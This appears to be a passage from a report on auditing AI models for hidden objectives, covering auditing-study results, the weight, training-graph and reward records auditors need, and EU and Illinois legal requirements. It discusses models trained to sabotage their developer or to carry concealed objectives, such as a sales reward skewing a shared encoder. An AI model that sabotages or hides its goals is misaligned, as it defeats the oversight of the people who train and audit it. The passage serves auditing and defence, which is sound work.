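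Internal vectors helped a lot in Minder and colleagues' tests but little in *AuditBench*. One likely reason is that *AuditBench*'s internal tools did not compare the model with its version from before the hidden behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also got most of their strongest results when a tool had an earlier version for comparison. They point out that many frontier models have no natural reference version. This is a bigger problem for outside auditors than for developers, who could keep one.

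Auditing is easier when a model's bad behavior is not concealed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate.

All these audits examined single language models. They show that an auditor can sometimes find an objective inside one model, especially with access to an earlier version of the model or its training data. They did not test whether the same auditor would notice harm that a retriever and a language model cause only in combination.

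### What records an auditor needs

The most useful records are copies of the weights from before and after each training run. Storage is seldom a serious obstacle, since a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an adapter takes far less. Developers should also keep adapters from different runs separate. For both the replica and *AuditBench*, the researchers trained new adapters on top of frozen earlier ones, then added the adapters together. The sum is convenient to use, but it doesn't show what each run contributed.

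The auditor also needs the training graph, a diagram of every training run that shows where each loss or reward entered, which parts its gradients passed through, where the developer blocked them, and which weights could change. For the bicycle assistant, the graph would show that the adapter was not frozen. An auditor who had only a list of parts, with the encoder marked as frozen, might conclude that the sales reward had changed only the language model.

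The record should include the code or reward model that produced each reward score, its version, any instructions to human raters, and the scores themselves. A reward described as "customer satisfaction" in a design document may be computed in the code as "bought something within an hour". The record should also document the training data and, if another model wrote any of it, identify that model and what it was trained on, because of the risk of subliminal learning. Prompts, search indexes and tool versions should be recorded too, because changing any of them can alter the system's behaviour even when every weight stays the same.

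A developer could supply false records. The auditor can make this harder by picking a few training steps at random and rerunning them from the saved weights, data and rewards. If the resulting weights differ from the next saved ones by more than small numerical errors, something is missing from the record. This requires more saved copies of the weights than a before-and-after comparison, but only around the chosen steps.

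### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some of these records. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation on training and testing, including what the model is "designed to optimise for", and give it to regulators on request. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their own systems. For the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk, the documentation must also describe, where applicable, how software components feed into each other.

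A recital to the Act limits the duties of a model's modifier to those that concern the modification, for example adding details of new training data to the existing documentation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The bicycle shop's small adapter would use far less. For high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, the Act requires a component's supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This could matter to the lender that bought the shop's encoder, though the Act doesn't specifically require earlier weights.

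Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits are required from January 1, 2028. The following details come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is an earlier version than the one the governor signed. The audit requirement covers frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

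That definition covers modified models, but it applies to one model at a time and does not mention adding up the computing used for separate models in one product. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and their safety frameworks must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

The audit checks whether the developer followed the act's rules on catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It is not a search for hidden objectives, and it would not cover selling expensive credit to hurried cyclists. The signed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. If a retriever and a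 language model cause harm only together, deciding whether the language model materially contributed may require the kind of replacement test described above.

Under the engrossed bill, auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but developers may require them to read those materials on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. A developer must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The section on audits does not require developers to keep earlier weights, training graphs or reward records.
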